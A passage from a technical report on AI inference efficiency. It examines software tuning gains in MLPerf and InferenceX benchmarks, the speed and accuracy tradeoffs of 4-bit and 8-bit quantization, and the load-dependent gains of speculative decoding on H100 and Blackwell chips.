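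The size of the gain depends partly on who did the tuning. NVIDIA submitted the first DeepSeek R1 server result, and Nebius, a cloud company, submitted the second. In the same April round, NVIDIA ran the test on four linked racks and reached 1,555,110 tokens per second, or about 5,400 per chip. That per-chip rate was 1.9 times September's, compared with 2.8 times for Nebius. Coordinating four racks may explain some of the shortfall, but a company that only installed the April software could not count on matching Nebius' result.

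Simpler cases improved much less. NAND Research, an analyst firm that works for technology vendors, reports that the cloud company Lambda gained 9% on Llama 3.1 8B over the same two rounds by updating NVIDIA's software on the same B200 server. A small dense model that fits on one chip has no experts to spread across chips and requires little communication between them, and engineers had been tuning software for such models for years.

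MLCommons published the next round on September 16, 2026. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports software gains of up to 1.6-fold since April but does not break them down by model. The best gain therefore fell from about 16% a month in the first interval to 9% a month in the second, even though the second figure may come from one of the tests that were new in April and had the most room for improvement. Intel's best gain since April was 36%, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*.

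*NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), a Russian news article on electrikman.ru, reports a much larger gain from the September round. MLCommons found that the best server result per chip on DeepSeek R1 had risen 5.7-fold in a year. It attributed the rise to new chips, lower precision and better software together, so the figure doesn't measure the gain from software alone. The GB300 had already achieved a 2.8-fold gain by April, which leaves a factor of about 2 for NVIDIA's new Rubin chips and any later software.

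### Large gains from a bad start

InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark, follows software more closely than MLPerf does. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, which was the benchmark's original name, describe how it reruns its tests every night on hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis reports these gains, two of them far larger than anything in MLPerf:

| Chip and model | Tokens per second per chip | Gain | Period |
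|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200, DeepSeek R1 | 508 to 907 | 1.8 | Update to SGLang 0.5.6 |
| AMD MI355X, Qwen3.5 | 1,300 to 6,400 | 4.9 | 3 months |
| AMD MI355X, Kimi K2.5 | | 7.7 | 25 days |
| AMD MI355X, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 to 2,256 | 110.5 | 26 days |

The B200 result comes from a pool of 16 chips with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000. The update to SGLang, an open-source serving engine similar to vLLM, added new kernels and applied CUDA Graphs to more of the work. The 1.8x gain occurred with few users at a time, which is consistent with the arithmetic of kernel gaps. A service with full batches would probably gain less.

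The MI355X, a chip from NVIDIA's main rival AMD, improved 7.7-fold on Kimi K2.5 because of a single correction to vLLM, which had been choosing the wrong attention kernel for this chip and model. An operator can make this correction only once, and gains nothing from it if it was already using the right kernel. An annual rate calculated from such a figure is meaningless, because the same pace over a year would multiply output several trillion times.

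The gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro is measured from a first version that barely worked. It gave each user 2.4 tokens per second, too slow for almost any product. After 31 sets of improvements, that rose to 9.4, still far below the roughly 35 that a typical provider of DeepSeek R1 offered. For Qwen3.5, SemiAnalysis advertises a larger gain than the table shows, up to 19-fold, but the chip's peak output rose 4.9-fold. The higher number presumably applies at a speed per user that the old software could hardly reach.

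Gains like these recur with each new model, because a new design needs new kernels, but they don't accumulate. For example, a chip might produce 2,000 tokens per second with last year's model, drop to 20 when the operator switches to a new one, and recover to 2,200 within a month. The engineers could report a 110-fold gain, but the chip would produce only 10% more tokens per second than before the switch.

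### How far to trust vendors' entries

Chip companies have a strong interest in these results and do much of the tuning. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each highlighted different models, scenarios and systems in the April round. When MLPerf introduced its DeepSeek R1 test, only NVIDIA's platform had results.

InferenceX also relies on the vendors. Chen and colleagues asked NVIDIA and AMD for settings close to those they recommend to customers. During preparation, AMD noticed that NVIDIA had included a warm-up, which spared its chips some start-up delays during the measurement. SemiAnalysis had not made the rule on warm-ups clear, and all parties agreed to disallow them for the time being.

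Some evidence suggests that others can repeat the vendors' results. AMD's partners came within 4% of AMD's own entries in April, according to NAND Research, and Nebius achieved the record on DeepSeek R1 outside NVIDIA. However, these are specialist companies working on a known test. An ordinary operator has to serve changing traffic with several models, and may put off updates to avoid breaking a working service.

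The original InferenceX tests probably understate the gain from prefix caching, because Chen and colleagues used random text as input so that caching would have no effect. A series based on those tests therefore omits the 3.5-fold improvement in the coding example, which may be larger than the total gain from kernel engineering over the same period. The newer test, which uses recorded agent sessions, includes the effect of caching.

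### Chips two or more years old

A fixed stock of chips ages, so efficiency gains on older chips matter more than gains on a rack in its first year. The ideal evidence would be several years of results for one model on the H100 at one latency target. NVIDIA's accounts of the last three MLPerf rounds contain no such series, and SemiAnalysis' articles on improvement over time mostly cover newer chips. NVIDIA (2025) reports that the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, ran DeepSeek R1 at 556 tokens per second per chip in the server scenario and 1,253 offline. But MLCommons did not verify these results, and results from one date can't show a rate of improvement. The nightly InferenceX runs have included the H100 since October 2025, so their raw results could eventually provide the missing series.

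There is a simple reason to expect smaller gains from older chips. Suppose that a decode step takes 100 milliseconds, of which 40 are unavoidable and 60 are waste, and that engineers halve the waste every year:

| Year | Step time, milliseconds | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | |
| 1 | 70 | 43% |
| 2 | 55 | 27% |
| 3 | 47.5 | 16% |

The engineers are equally successful every year, but the gain keeps shrinking, and total output can never rise more than 2.5-fold.

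The mature cases in MLPerf offer a rough guide to the pace of improvement. Output rose 9% in Lambda's results on Llama 3.1 8B and 21% on Llama 3.1 405B offline, each over about seven months, or 17% and 40% a year. At those rates, output would double in about four and a half years and two years, respectively. Both cases involve chips newer than the H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, so the H100 may well improve more slowly. The H100 also lacks 4-bit arithmetic and the links between chips in a 72-chip rack, so it cannot use some of the newest methods.

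A freeze on new chips might slow this decline. Chip companies now have good reason to focus on the products they are trying to sell, so software for older chips may look mature partly because it has been neglected. If operators couldn't buy replacements, they would have more reason to pay for better software for the chips they own. AI coding agents could make that work cheaper. SemiAnalysis finds that they already speed up tuning within known patterns, although new kinds of optimisation still need expert judgment.

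## Quantization: running models with fewer bits

Better serving software wastes less of a chip's time, but the chip still has to read the model's weights at every decode step. Quantization makes the weights smaller by storing them in fewer bits, and sometimes the chip also calculates with fewer bits. The lost precision can make the model's answers worse.

### How a number fits into 4 bits

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent and the rest for the digits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 combinations, 8 bits allow 256 and 4 bits allow only 16. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov et al., 2025) lists the positive values of the standard 4-bit format: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The only other values are zero and the negatives of those seven.

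Most of a model's weights are much smaller than 0.5 and would round to zero. Engineers therefore divide the weights into small blocks and store a shared scale factor with each block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, for example, a scale of 0.02 lets the format store that weight as 6. A weight of 0.09 becomes 4.5, which rounds to 4, so the chip reads it as 0.08. Any weight below 0.005 becomes zero. If the block also contained a weight of 1.2, the scale would have to be 0.2, and every weight below 0.05 would become zero. With smaller blocks, a large weight affects fewer others, but there are more scales to store.

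Two 4-bit formats are common. In MXFP4, each group of 32 numbers shares a scale that must be a power of two, and the format uses an average of 4.25 bits per number. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, each group of 16 numbers shares a more precise scale, and the average is 4.5 bits per number.

### What to quantize, and when

The simplest option is to quantize only the weights. Activations, the intermediate numbers the chip calculates for each token, are harder to quantize because a few can be 100 times larger than the average. But the chip can use its faster low-precision arithmetic only if both the weights and the activations are in a low-precision format.

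Operators can also quantize the KV cache. NVIDIA reduced the cache from 16 to 8 bits for its MLPerf entries on DeepSeek R1. *XFP* (2026) reports that using 8 bits for the cache and the model's final layer left a Qwen model's score on school mathematics nearly unchanged, at 76.4% against 76.1%. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a 4-bit cache caused no loss on reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but a 3-bit cache caused a loss of over 1.5% on those models and over 5% on smaller ones.

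Engineers usually quantize a model after training. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ run sample text through the model and use the results to reduce the rounding errors that matter most. A developer can instead train the model in low precision, so that it learns to work with rounded numbers. OpenAI did this in the later training of its GPT-OSS models, which store most of their parameters in MXFP4. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes using 4-bit numbers in the main training run as well. Egiazarian and colleagues found that extra training reduced the losses from MXFP4 but had very little effect with NVFP4.

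### Three gains, and which chips get them

Quantization can raise a chip's output in three ways:

- The chip reads fewer bytes per step, which speeds up memory-bound decoding.
- Smaller weights leave more memory for caches, so the chip can serve more users at once.
- Low-precision arithmetic is faster, which helps with prefill and very large batches.

Any accelerator can get the first two gains, because it can unpack 4-bit weights into 16-bit numbers just before it multiplies them. Faster arithmetic needs special circuits, which older chips lack:

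| NVIDIA chips | 8-bit floating-point arithmetic | 4-bit floating-point arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | No | No |
| H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| B200, GB200, GB300 (the "Blackwell" generation) | Yes | Yes |

The A100 can calculate with 8-bit integers, so it isn't entirely without low-precision arithmetic.

On a B200, Egiazarian and colleagues ran a single layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model up to 3.6 times as fast in 4 bits as in 16 bits, close to the theoretical maximum of 4. The whole model ran up to 2.2 times as fast. An operator already using 8 bits would gain less from switching to 4.

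Owners of H100s get no gain from 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA reports a roughly fivefold advantage for the GB300 over the H200 on DeepSeek R1, and 4-bit arithmetic accounts for part of it, but that figure compares two different chips rather than measuring a gain on the same chip.

### The 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits

In the earlier example, the 8-bit model takes up 70 GB of an 80 GB H100 and leaves 10 GB for the caches of 30 users, at 2,000 tokens each. At 4 bits, the weights take 35 GB and leave 45 GB, enough for 137 users:

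| Case | Users | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second from the chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 30 | 42 | 1,250 | |
| 4-bit weights, same users | 30 | 75 | 2,240 | 1.8 |
| 4-bit weights, memory full | 137 | 42 | 5,700 | 4.6 |
| The same, counting 16-bit arithmetic | 137 | 30 | 4,200 | 3.3 |

The ideal gain is 4.6-fold. Halving the size of the weights would by itself at most double output, but the chip also has room for more than four times as many users.

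The ideal figure leaves out the time spent on arithmetic. An H100 that unpacks 4-bit weights calculates in 16 bits, at half its 8-bit speed. For 137 users, the main calculations take at least 19 milliseconds per step, longer than the 10 milliseconds needed to read the weights, so the gain falls to 3.3-fold. Real chips also run below their peak speed. In *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025), an H100 reached at most 70% of its 8-bit peak on large matrices and about a tenth on small ones. In the MXFP4 and NVFP4 formats, the scale factors take up another 2 to 4 GB, which leaves room for about 125 to 130 users.

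The gain also depends on how short of memory the operator is. Suppose an operator spreads the 8-bit model over eight H100s, and communication between them takes no time. Each chip then has room for 217 users. Switching to 4-bit weights raises this to only 231, and the slower 16-bit arithmetic cuts output from about 5,900 to 4,200 tokens per second per chip, so this operator is better off keeping the 8-bit weights.

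Quantization can help more if it lets an operator run a model on one chip instead of splitting it across several. Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 GB at 16 bits, so it takes at least two 80 GB chips, but the 4-bit version fits on one. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), eliminating communication between chips can raise throughput more than the quantization itself.

### Measured speed and accuracy

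Few published tests measure speed and accuracy on the same quantized model. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, searched for both on models with 9 to 20 billion parameters. Of the models they found, these allow the closest comparison, with all changes measured against 16 bits:

| Model and chip | Format | Speed gain, one user | Speed gain, heavier work | Change in accuracy, points |
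|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, H20 | 8-bit weights and activations | 2.06 | 1.68 (long prompt) | -0.3 to 0.0 on MMLU |
| Qwen3-14B, H20 | 4-bit weights | 2.05 | 1.42 (long prompt) | -1.2 on MMLU, -4.2 on GSM8K |
| Gemma 3 12B, H100 | 4-bit weights | 1.35 to 1.37 | 1.01 to 1.02 (256 users) | -2.3 to -3.5 on one MMLU subject |

The H20 is from the same generation as the H100. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school math problems. The Qwen accuracy figures come from separate tests, possibly of slightly different versions, and the Gemma figures are based on only 311 questions.

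In the Gemma test, the gain from quantization depends on batch size. With one user, the work is memory-bound, so smaller weights help. With 256 users, it is compute-bound, and the gain nearly disappears because the chip still calculates in 16 bits. The test used the same batch size before and after quantization, so it leaves out any gain from using the freed memory to serve more users at once.

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques et al., 2024) found the same pattern on Llama 3.1 models. Four-bit weights were the most cost-efficient when the server handled requests one at a time, but 8-bit weights and activations gave the highest throughput with continuous batching. An operator with many H100s is therefore likely to gain more from 8 bits than from 4.

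Using fewer bits improves efficiency only if the kernels handle the format well. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested two models in vLLM with 16 concurrent requests. The 8-bit version of the larger model, which has 27 billion parameters, took 2.3 times as long as the 16-bit version, while the NVFP4 version was 1.2 times as fast as the 16-bit version. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), two 8-bit methods used more energy than the original 32-bit model.

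### Separating quantization from better software

Advertised gains from quantization often include a switch to faster serving software. Han and Qu (2026), in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, separated the two on NVIDIA's RTX A5000, a workstation card with 24 GB of memory. They ran Llama 3.1 8B in three setups: the Hugging Face library with 16-bit weights, vLLM with 16-bit weights, and vLLM with 4-bit weights and a specialised kernel called Marlin. Comparing the first two gives the gain from the software, and comparing the last two gives the gain from the 4-bit weights and their kernel:

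| Requests at once | Gain from vLLM | Gain from 4-bit weights and kernel | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 2.40 | 2.99 |
| 16 | 1.37 | 2.26 | 3.10 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| 64 | 1.90 | 1.36 | 2.58 |

An operator that already used vLLM and ran 64 requests at once would gain only 36% from switching to 4 bits. Two other models of similar size gave nearly the same result. Han and Qu's first comparison showed a 10.6-fold total gain, but the Hugging Face setup was limited to batches of eight. Removing that limit and using the same method to select output words in both setups reduced the total gain to 2.58-fold.

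These figures combine the effects of the kernel and the 4-bit weights, but another test shows how much the kernel matters. With the Hugging Face library's standard 4-bit kernel, the quantized model ran 15% to 28% slower than the 16-bit one. That kernel unpacked the weights in a separate step, whereas Marlin unpacks them during the multiplication.

Quantization also let the card handle more requests at once. The 16-bit model ran out of memory at 96 requests in the Hugging Face setup, while the 4-bit model handled 256, the most that Han and Qu tried. However, going from 64 to 256 requests with Marlin raised total output by only 4%, because the card was already near its maximum speed at 64. The prompts averaged only about 12 tokens, which kept the caches small. Longer texts would fill the memory sooner, so the space freed by quantization would probably be more useful.

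### Where accuracy suffers

Careful quantization lowers scores on ordinary tests only slightly. Kurtić and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. On one set of standard tests, the 8-bit versions kept an average of 99.75% of the original score, and versions with 4-bit weights kept 99.36%. Many differences of this size are too small to interpret. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Kadvani and colleagues found changes from -3 to +6 points, all of which could be due to chance.

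Quantizing the activations to 4 bits as well, which Blackwell's fastest arithmetic requires, costs more. Egiazarian and colleagues measured these results on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Format of weights and activations | Share of the original score kept, best method |
|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 99.6% |
| NVFP4 | 96.1% |
| 4-bit integers | 94.7% |
| MXFP4 | 93.3% |

Larger models lost less, keeping up to 98% to 99% in both NVFP4 and MXFP4.

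#### Long reasoning

Reasoning models can lose capacity in a second way, because a badly quantized model may write more tokens. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems. The last column divides the original number of correct answers per token by the quantized model's, which gives the increase in token throughput needed just to produce as many correct answers per chip:

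| Version | Correct answers | Average tokens per problem | Throughput increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 | |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 | 1.6 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 | 2.0 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 | 8.2 |

With 4-bit weights and everything else at 16 bits, accuracy and reasoning length stayed close to the original model's. In 52% of the 3-bit AWQ model's errors, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Making words such as "wait" and "but" less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% across the models tested, usually without reducing accuracy.

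This was the smallest of five models, and the larger ones lost less accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter model lost an average of 4% of its accuracy with 3-bit AWQ weights. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, the best 8-bit method lowered accuracy by less than one point on every model tested, while 4-bit weights and activations lowered it by over 10% on the smaller models.

#### Long inputs and other languages

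The memory freed by 4-bit weights helps most with long inputs. In the worked example, an H100 has room for one user at 32,000 tokens with 8-bit weights and eight with 4-bit weights. The coding agent's median request of 140,000 tokens fits with 4-bit weights but not with 8-bit.

These tasks are also the ones where 4-bit models are least reliable. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru et al., 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on longer writing tasks. Two 8-bit methods reduced average performance by 0.2% and 0.8%, and three 4-bit methods reduced it by 1.8%, 2.7% and 6.9%. When the models had to find facts in texts of 128,000 tokens, the average loss at 4 bits reached 23%. The largest drop was 59%, for Llama 3.1 70B with a 4-bit method that is the default in some widely used software. The same method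 slightly improved the score of Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of nearly the same size.

The tests covered 26 languages, and accuracy fell up to five times as much in other languages as in English. The worst 4-bit method reduced accuracy by 14% in widely used languages other than English, while no 4-bit method reduced it by more than 4.6% in English. An operator that tests its quantized model only in English could therefore overstate how much useful work its chips do for people who use other languages.

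Converting a model to 8 bits can hurt it more than converting it to 4. *OWL* (2025) tested how well models recognise passages from books. An 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 25 points on translated passages, while the 4-bit version did not show a similar drop. The quality of a particular conversion can matter more than its number of bits, so operators need to test each one on their own tasks.

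### Why the gain runs out

An operator can gain from moving a model from 16 to 8 bits only once, and many models already use 8 bits or fewer. DeepSeek released R1 with 8-bit weights, and GPT-OSS was 4-bit from the start. As more developers train for low precision, new models will already have this gain when they are released.

Each further halving also saves less memory. In the worked example, going from 8 to 4 bits frees 35 GB, but going from 4 to 2 bits would free only 17.5 GB. That second step would raise the number of users from 137 to 190 and ideal output by a factor of 1.4. On an H100, output would not rise, because 16-bit arithmetic already limits it.

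Two bits allow only four values per weight, so 2-bit quantization loses much more of the original information. *Rotate, Clip, and Partition* (2025) reports that an existing method failed to produce a working 2-bit version of a mathematics model, while a new method that spaces the values more flexibly succeeded. A working model may still be much less accurate than the original.

An operator that already serves 8-bit models in large batches may gain more from quantizing the KV cache further than from doing the same to the weights. In the eight-chip example, storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 8 would raise output from about 5,900 to 8,400 tokens per second per chip, or 1.4-fold, if unpacking took no time. Storing the cache this way wouldn't require 4-bit arithmetic, so it would also work on H100s.

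## Speculative decoding: checking several drafted tokens at once

Even with quantized weights, an ordinary serving engine runs the whole model once for every token a user receives. Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one run. A fast drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in a single pass.

### One round of drafting and checking

Suppose a model has written "The capital of France" and the drafter proposes "is", "Paris", a comma and "which" as the next four tokens. The full model can process all four guesses together in one pass, as it processes a prompt during prefill. The pass gives the full model's probabilities for the next token at five positions, after the existing text and after each guess.

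The server then goes through the guesses in order, comparing p, the probability the full model gives a guess, with q, the probability the drafter gave it. If p is at least as large as q, the server accepts the guess. Otherwise, it accepts the guess with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards that guess and all later ones. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave too little probability, in proportion to the shortfall p − q. If it accepts all four guesses, it draws a fifth token from the full model's probabilities at the last position. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes this rule and notes that the output follows exactly the full model's distribution.

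A poor drafter makes the service slower but doesn't make its answers worse, as an example with two possible tokens shows. The full model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, while the drafter gives them 80% and 20%. The drafter proposes A 80% of the time and the server accepts it with probability 60/80, so A appears 60% of the time. The drafter proposes B 20% of the time, and the server always accepts it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the server rejects A and replaces it with B, so B appears 40% of the time in total and both tokens match the full model's probabilities.

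In practice, outputs still differ slightly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that turning speculation on changed answers even when the model always chose the most likely token, but so did changing the batch size without speculation. They attribute both effects to small rounding differences in the chip's arithmetic.

### How many tokens a round yields

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, derived the average number of tokens per round. They assumed that each guess has the same chance a of acceptance, regardless of the others. With k drafted tokens, the average is:

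tokens per round = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

The 1 is the token that every round yields, a is the chance that the server accepts the first guess, a² is the chance that it accepts the first two, and so on. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, a round yields 3.36 tokens on average.

Each additional guess in a draft adds less than the one before. At the same acceptance rate, eight guesses yield 4.33 tokens on average, and even much longer drafts cannot average more than 5. Later guesses are also usually less accurate than earlier ones. On difficult science questions, Liu and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 92%, 68% and 38% for the first, second and third guesses of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model.

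### Why the gain depends on load

When decoding is memory-bound, checking five positions takes little longer than producing one token, because the chip reads the same weights either way. If drafting takes no time, output rises by a factor of up to 3.36. When decoding is compute-bound, checking five positions takes about five times as long, so output falls by about a third, to 3.36 ÷ 5, or 0.67, of what it would be without speculative decoding.

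The 70-billion-parameter model on an H100 becomes compute-bound at about 295 tokens per pass. With five positions per user, 59 users are enough to reach that threshold. Counting only the weights and the main arithmetic, the gain changes with the number of users as follows:

| Users in the batch | Output with speculation, relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|
| 1 to 59 | 3.36 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 198 | 1.0 |
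| 295 or more | 0.67 |

Drafting also takes time. If the drafter needs a fraction c of the full model's time for each guess, the memory-bound gain falls by a factor of 1 + kc.

### Where the drafts come from

The original method drafts tokens with a separate small model that shares the full model's vocabulary. Liu and colleagues paired Llama 3 70B with a 1-billion-parameter drafter, which took 12.5% as long per pass, and Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter, which took an estimated 37.5% as long. On school mathematics, the server accepted 75% of the guesses for Llama 3 70B and 81% for Qwen3-8B. With three guesses per round, the formula gives a gain of 2.0 for Llama 3 70B but only 1.4 for Qwen3-8B, despite its higher acceptance rate. Qwen3-8B's drafter also needs its own KV cache, which raised memory use per token by 78%.

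EAGLE and its successor EAGLE-3 avoid most of this overhead. They add roughly one layer to the full model and use the model's internal values to predict the next tokens. In the same tests, this layer added 1% to 5% to the weights and 1% to 3% to the cache. Each model needs its own trained layer.

With multi-token prediction, the developer trains the extra prediction layers together with the model, so the drafter is ready when the model comes out. GLM-4.5-Air produced 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens this way on the science questions. Its public release contains only the layer for the first guess. The server reuses that layer for later guesses, which probably explains why their acceptance rates fell so quickly.

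The simplest drafter uses no model. It searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the last few words and proposes whatever followed them there. This usually works worse than EAGLE, but it suits code editing, where much of the answer repeats the input. For requests with a lot of repetition, it was up to 53% faster than the EAGLE methods with three guesses and up to twice as fast with five.

### Measurements at several batch sizes

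Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the gain shrinks as batches grow, but they disagree on the batch size at which it disappears. The first row below comes from Liu and colleagues. The second comes from *EAGLE-3* (2025), which reports tests by the team behind the SGLang engine, and the third from *AgentSpec* (2026), which tested a coding agent. The last two rows come from *SpecSearch* (Yildirim, Zeyrek and Chen, 2026).

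| Model and drafter | Chip | Gain with few requests | Gain with many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE | H100 | 1.73 (1 request) | 1.21 (128) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE-3 | H100 | 2.36 (1) | 1.38 (64) |
| Qwen3-8B, EAGLE-3 | | Over 2.5 (1) | Below 1 (more than 32) |
| Qwen3-4B, DFlash, 15 guesses | RTX 5090 | 3.50 (2) | 0.76 (64) |
| Qwen3-4B, DFlash, adjusted number of guesses | H100 | 3.5 (8) | 1.2 (128) |

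DFlash is a recent drafter that proposes a whole block of tokens in one pass. In a related test with longer answers, the server checked 16 positions per round and accepted about 10 tokens. If arithmetic were the only limit, output should therefore fall to about 10/16, or 0.62, of the ordinary rate. The measured 0.76 is plausible for a chip close to that limit.

Drafters can also propose several alternatives for each position, forming a tree. Trees raise the number of accepted tokens but waste more computation. On Qwen3-8B, a tree of 21 guesses made decoding 1.85 times as fast for a single request, compared with 1.65 times for a chain of three. With 64 concurrent requests, the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every task that Liu and colleagues tried, while the chain was still faster.

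The speed-up also depends on the serving software. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times at large batch sizes, after extensive work on an EAGLE system for production use. Results from a less carefully tuned engine may therefore understate what a large operator can achieve.

### Large gains at a fixed speed

NVIDIA reports one of the largest gains, on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Within about two months of the model's release, output per B200 chip rose from about 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per second after engineers added an EAGLE-3 drafter, measured at a speed of 100 tokens per second for each user.

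Speculative decoding may not explain the whole increase. The lower figure comes from the public InferenceMAX results, which stopped at 64 simultaneous requests. In the same article, NVIDIA also credits larger batches and a better way of splitting the model across chips for reaching 30,000, and it does not say how much each of the three contributed.

The gain also applies only at that speed. Consider again the 70-billion-parameter model on one H100, with 2,000 tokens of cache per user, free drafting and memory capacity left aside:

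| Tokens per second promised to each user | Ordinary decoding, tokens per second from the chip | With speculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,650 | 7,400 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 3,800 | 7,400 | 2.0 |
| No minimum | 5,900 | 7,400 | 1.3 |

To give each user 40 tokens per second, ordinary decoding has to finish every pass in 25 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, which leaves 4 to read the caches of only 41 users. With speculation, each pass yields 3.36 tokens per user, so it can take 84 milliseconds, long enough to serve 186 users. Most of this 4.5-fold gain comes from the larger batch. An operator with no minimum speed to meet could use a large batch without speculation, so speculation adds only about 25% to its output.

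Using its model of inference costs, Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding with an 80% acceptance rate raises throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for Llama 3.1 405B "at a fixed cost per token". If the cost of an hour on a chip also stays the same, the chip must produce the same number of tokens per hour. The gains must therefore be in the speed each user gets, and they can't be added to a fleet's total output.

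### Switching speculation off under load

The best number of guesses depends on the load, so a server can adjust it as requests arrive. TurboSpec, introduced as SmartSpec in *Optimizing Speculative Decoding for Serving Large Language Models Using Goodput* (Liu, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), does this before each step. It uses recent acceptance rates and the batch size to estimate how many useful tokens per second different numbers of guesses would produce, then picks the best number, which can be zero.

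A fixed number of guesses fails because the best number depends on the request rate. In tests on an A100 running a model with 7 billion parameters, three or five guesses worked best at 4 requests per second. Above 12 requests per second, five guesses no longer helped, and above 16, even three made the service slower. These tests used an acceptance rate of 70% and short answers.

Popular engines now offer similar controls. vLLM lets the operator set the number of guesses for each range of batch sizes, while SGLang adjusts the number according to how many recent guesses were accepted. Yildirim and colleagues found that, on an H100, 15 guesses worked best for up to 20 requests and 3 worked best for the largest batches. Across four kinds of chip, choosing the best settings for each workload produced 1.36 times as many tokens as always drafting 15.

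The same tradeoff appears in diffusion language models, which work on a whole block of tokens at once. *Optimus* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary decoding needed about 512 concurrent requests to use an A100 fully. A diffusion model with blocks of 32 tokens needed only about 16, because those requests also add up to 512 token positions. Above 128 requests, the diffusion model could be slower than ordinary decoding.

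### A capped fleet that runs full

An operator that can't add chips and always has requests waiting will fill every batch. Speculative decoding then adds output only if a full batch still leaves arithmetic capacity idle. This is more likely with long texts, because the chip spends more of each pass reading the requests' caches. It reads each cache once per pass, however many drafted tokens it checks.

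Suppose eight H100s share one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and fill their memory with caches. With peak speeds, free drafting and four guesses at 80% acceptance, the results are:

| Tokens held for each user | Users per chip | Ordinary decoding, tokens per second per chip | With speculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 217 | 5,900 | 7,400 | 1.3 |
| 8,000 | 54 | 2,200 | 4,500 | 2.1 |
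| 32,000 | 14 | 570 | 1,750 | 3.1 |

Real gains will be lower. If the chips reach 70% of their peak arithmetic speed, the gain at 2,000 tokens falls to 1.1, or 1.2 if the operator drafts only two tokens. Gains were similar in both H100 tests, at about 1.2 with 128 requests. A reasonable estimate is therefore 10% to 20% for a full fleet serving short conversations with a dense model.

There is less direct evidence for long texts, but it is consistent with this. With 64 requests on the RTX 5090, drafting 15 tokens reduced output by about 15% to 25% when answers had 256 tokens, but increased it by 30% when they had 2,048. The gains in the table also assume that the drafter predicts tokens equally well at every length, which an operator would have to check.

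The drafter also takes up memory. In the RTX 5090 tests, it reduced cache space by 27%, because the memory budget was only about 15.7 GB and the full model was small. When Yildirim and colleagues cut the budget to 8 GB, every speculative setup that fit produced less than half as many tokens as ordinary decoding. The drafter's memory use matters much less for a large model with an EAGLE layer.

Speculation can also fill idle time when several chips share a model. If each chip holds some of the layers, the chips need several batches in progress to stay busy, and each batch needs its own caches. *Spexis* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) let the first chips start on guessed tokens while later chips were still checking them, which required no extra caches. It was up to 34% faster than the best ordinary way of dividing the model.

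Many operators already have part of these gains. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) describes drafting three tokens per round as a common production setting. An operator that already does this can gain further only from a better drafter or better adjustment to the load.

### Mixture-of-experts models

For small batches, speculative decoding can help mixture-of-experts models less, because different guesses may need different experts, and checking them then makes the chip read more weights. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that using three guesses made Mixtral, an older model with eight large experts per layer, 39% faster on code but 54% slower on mathematics.

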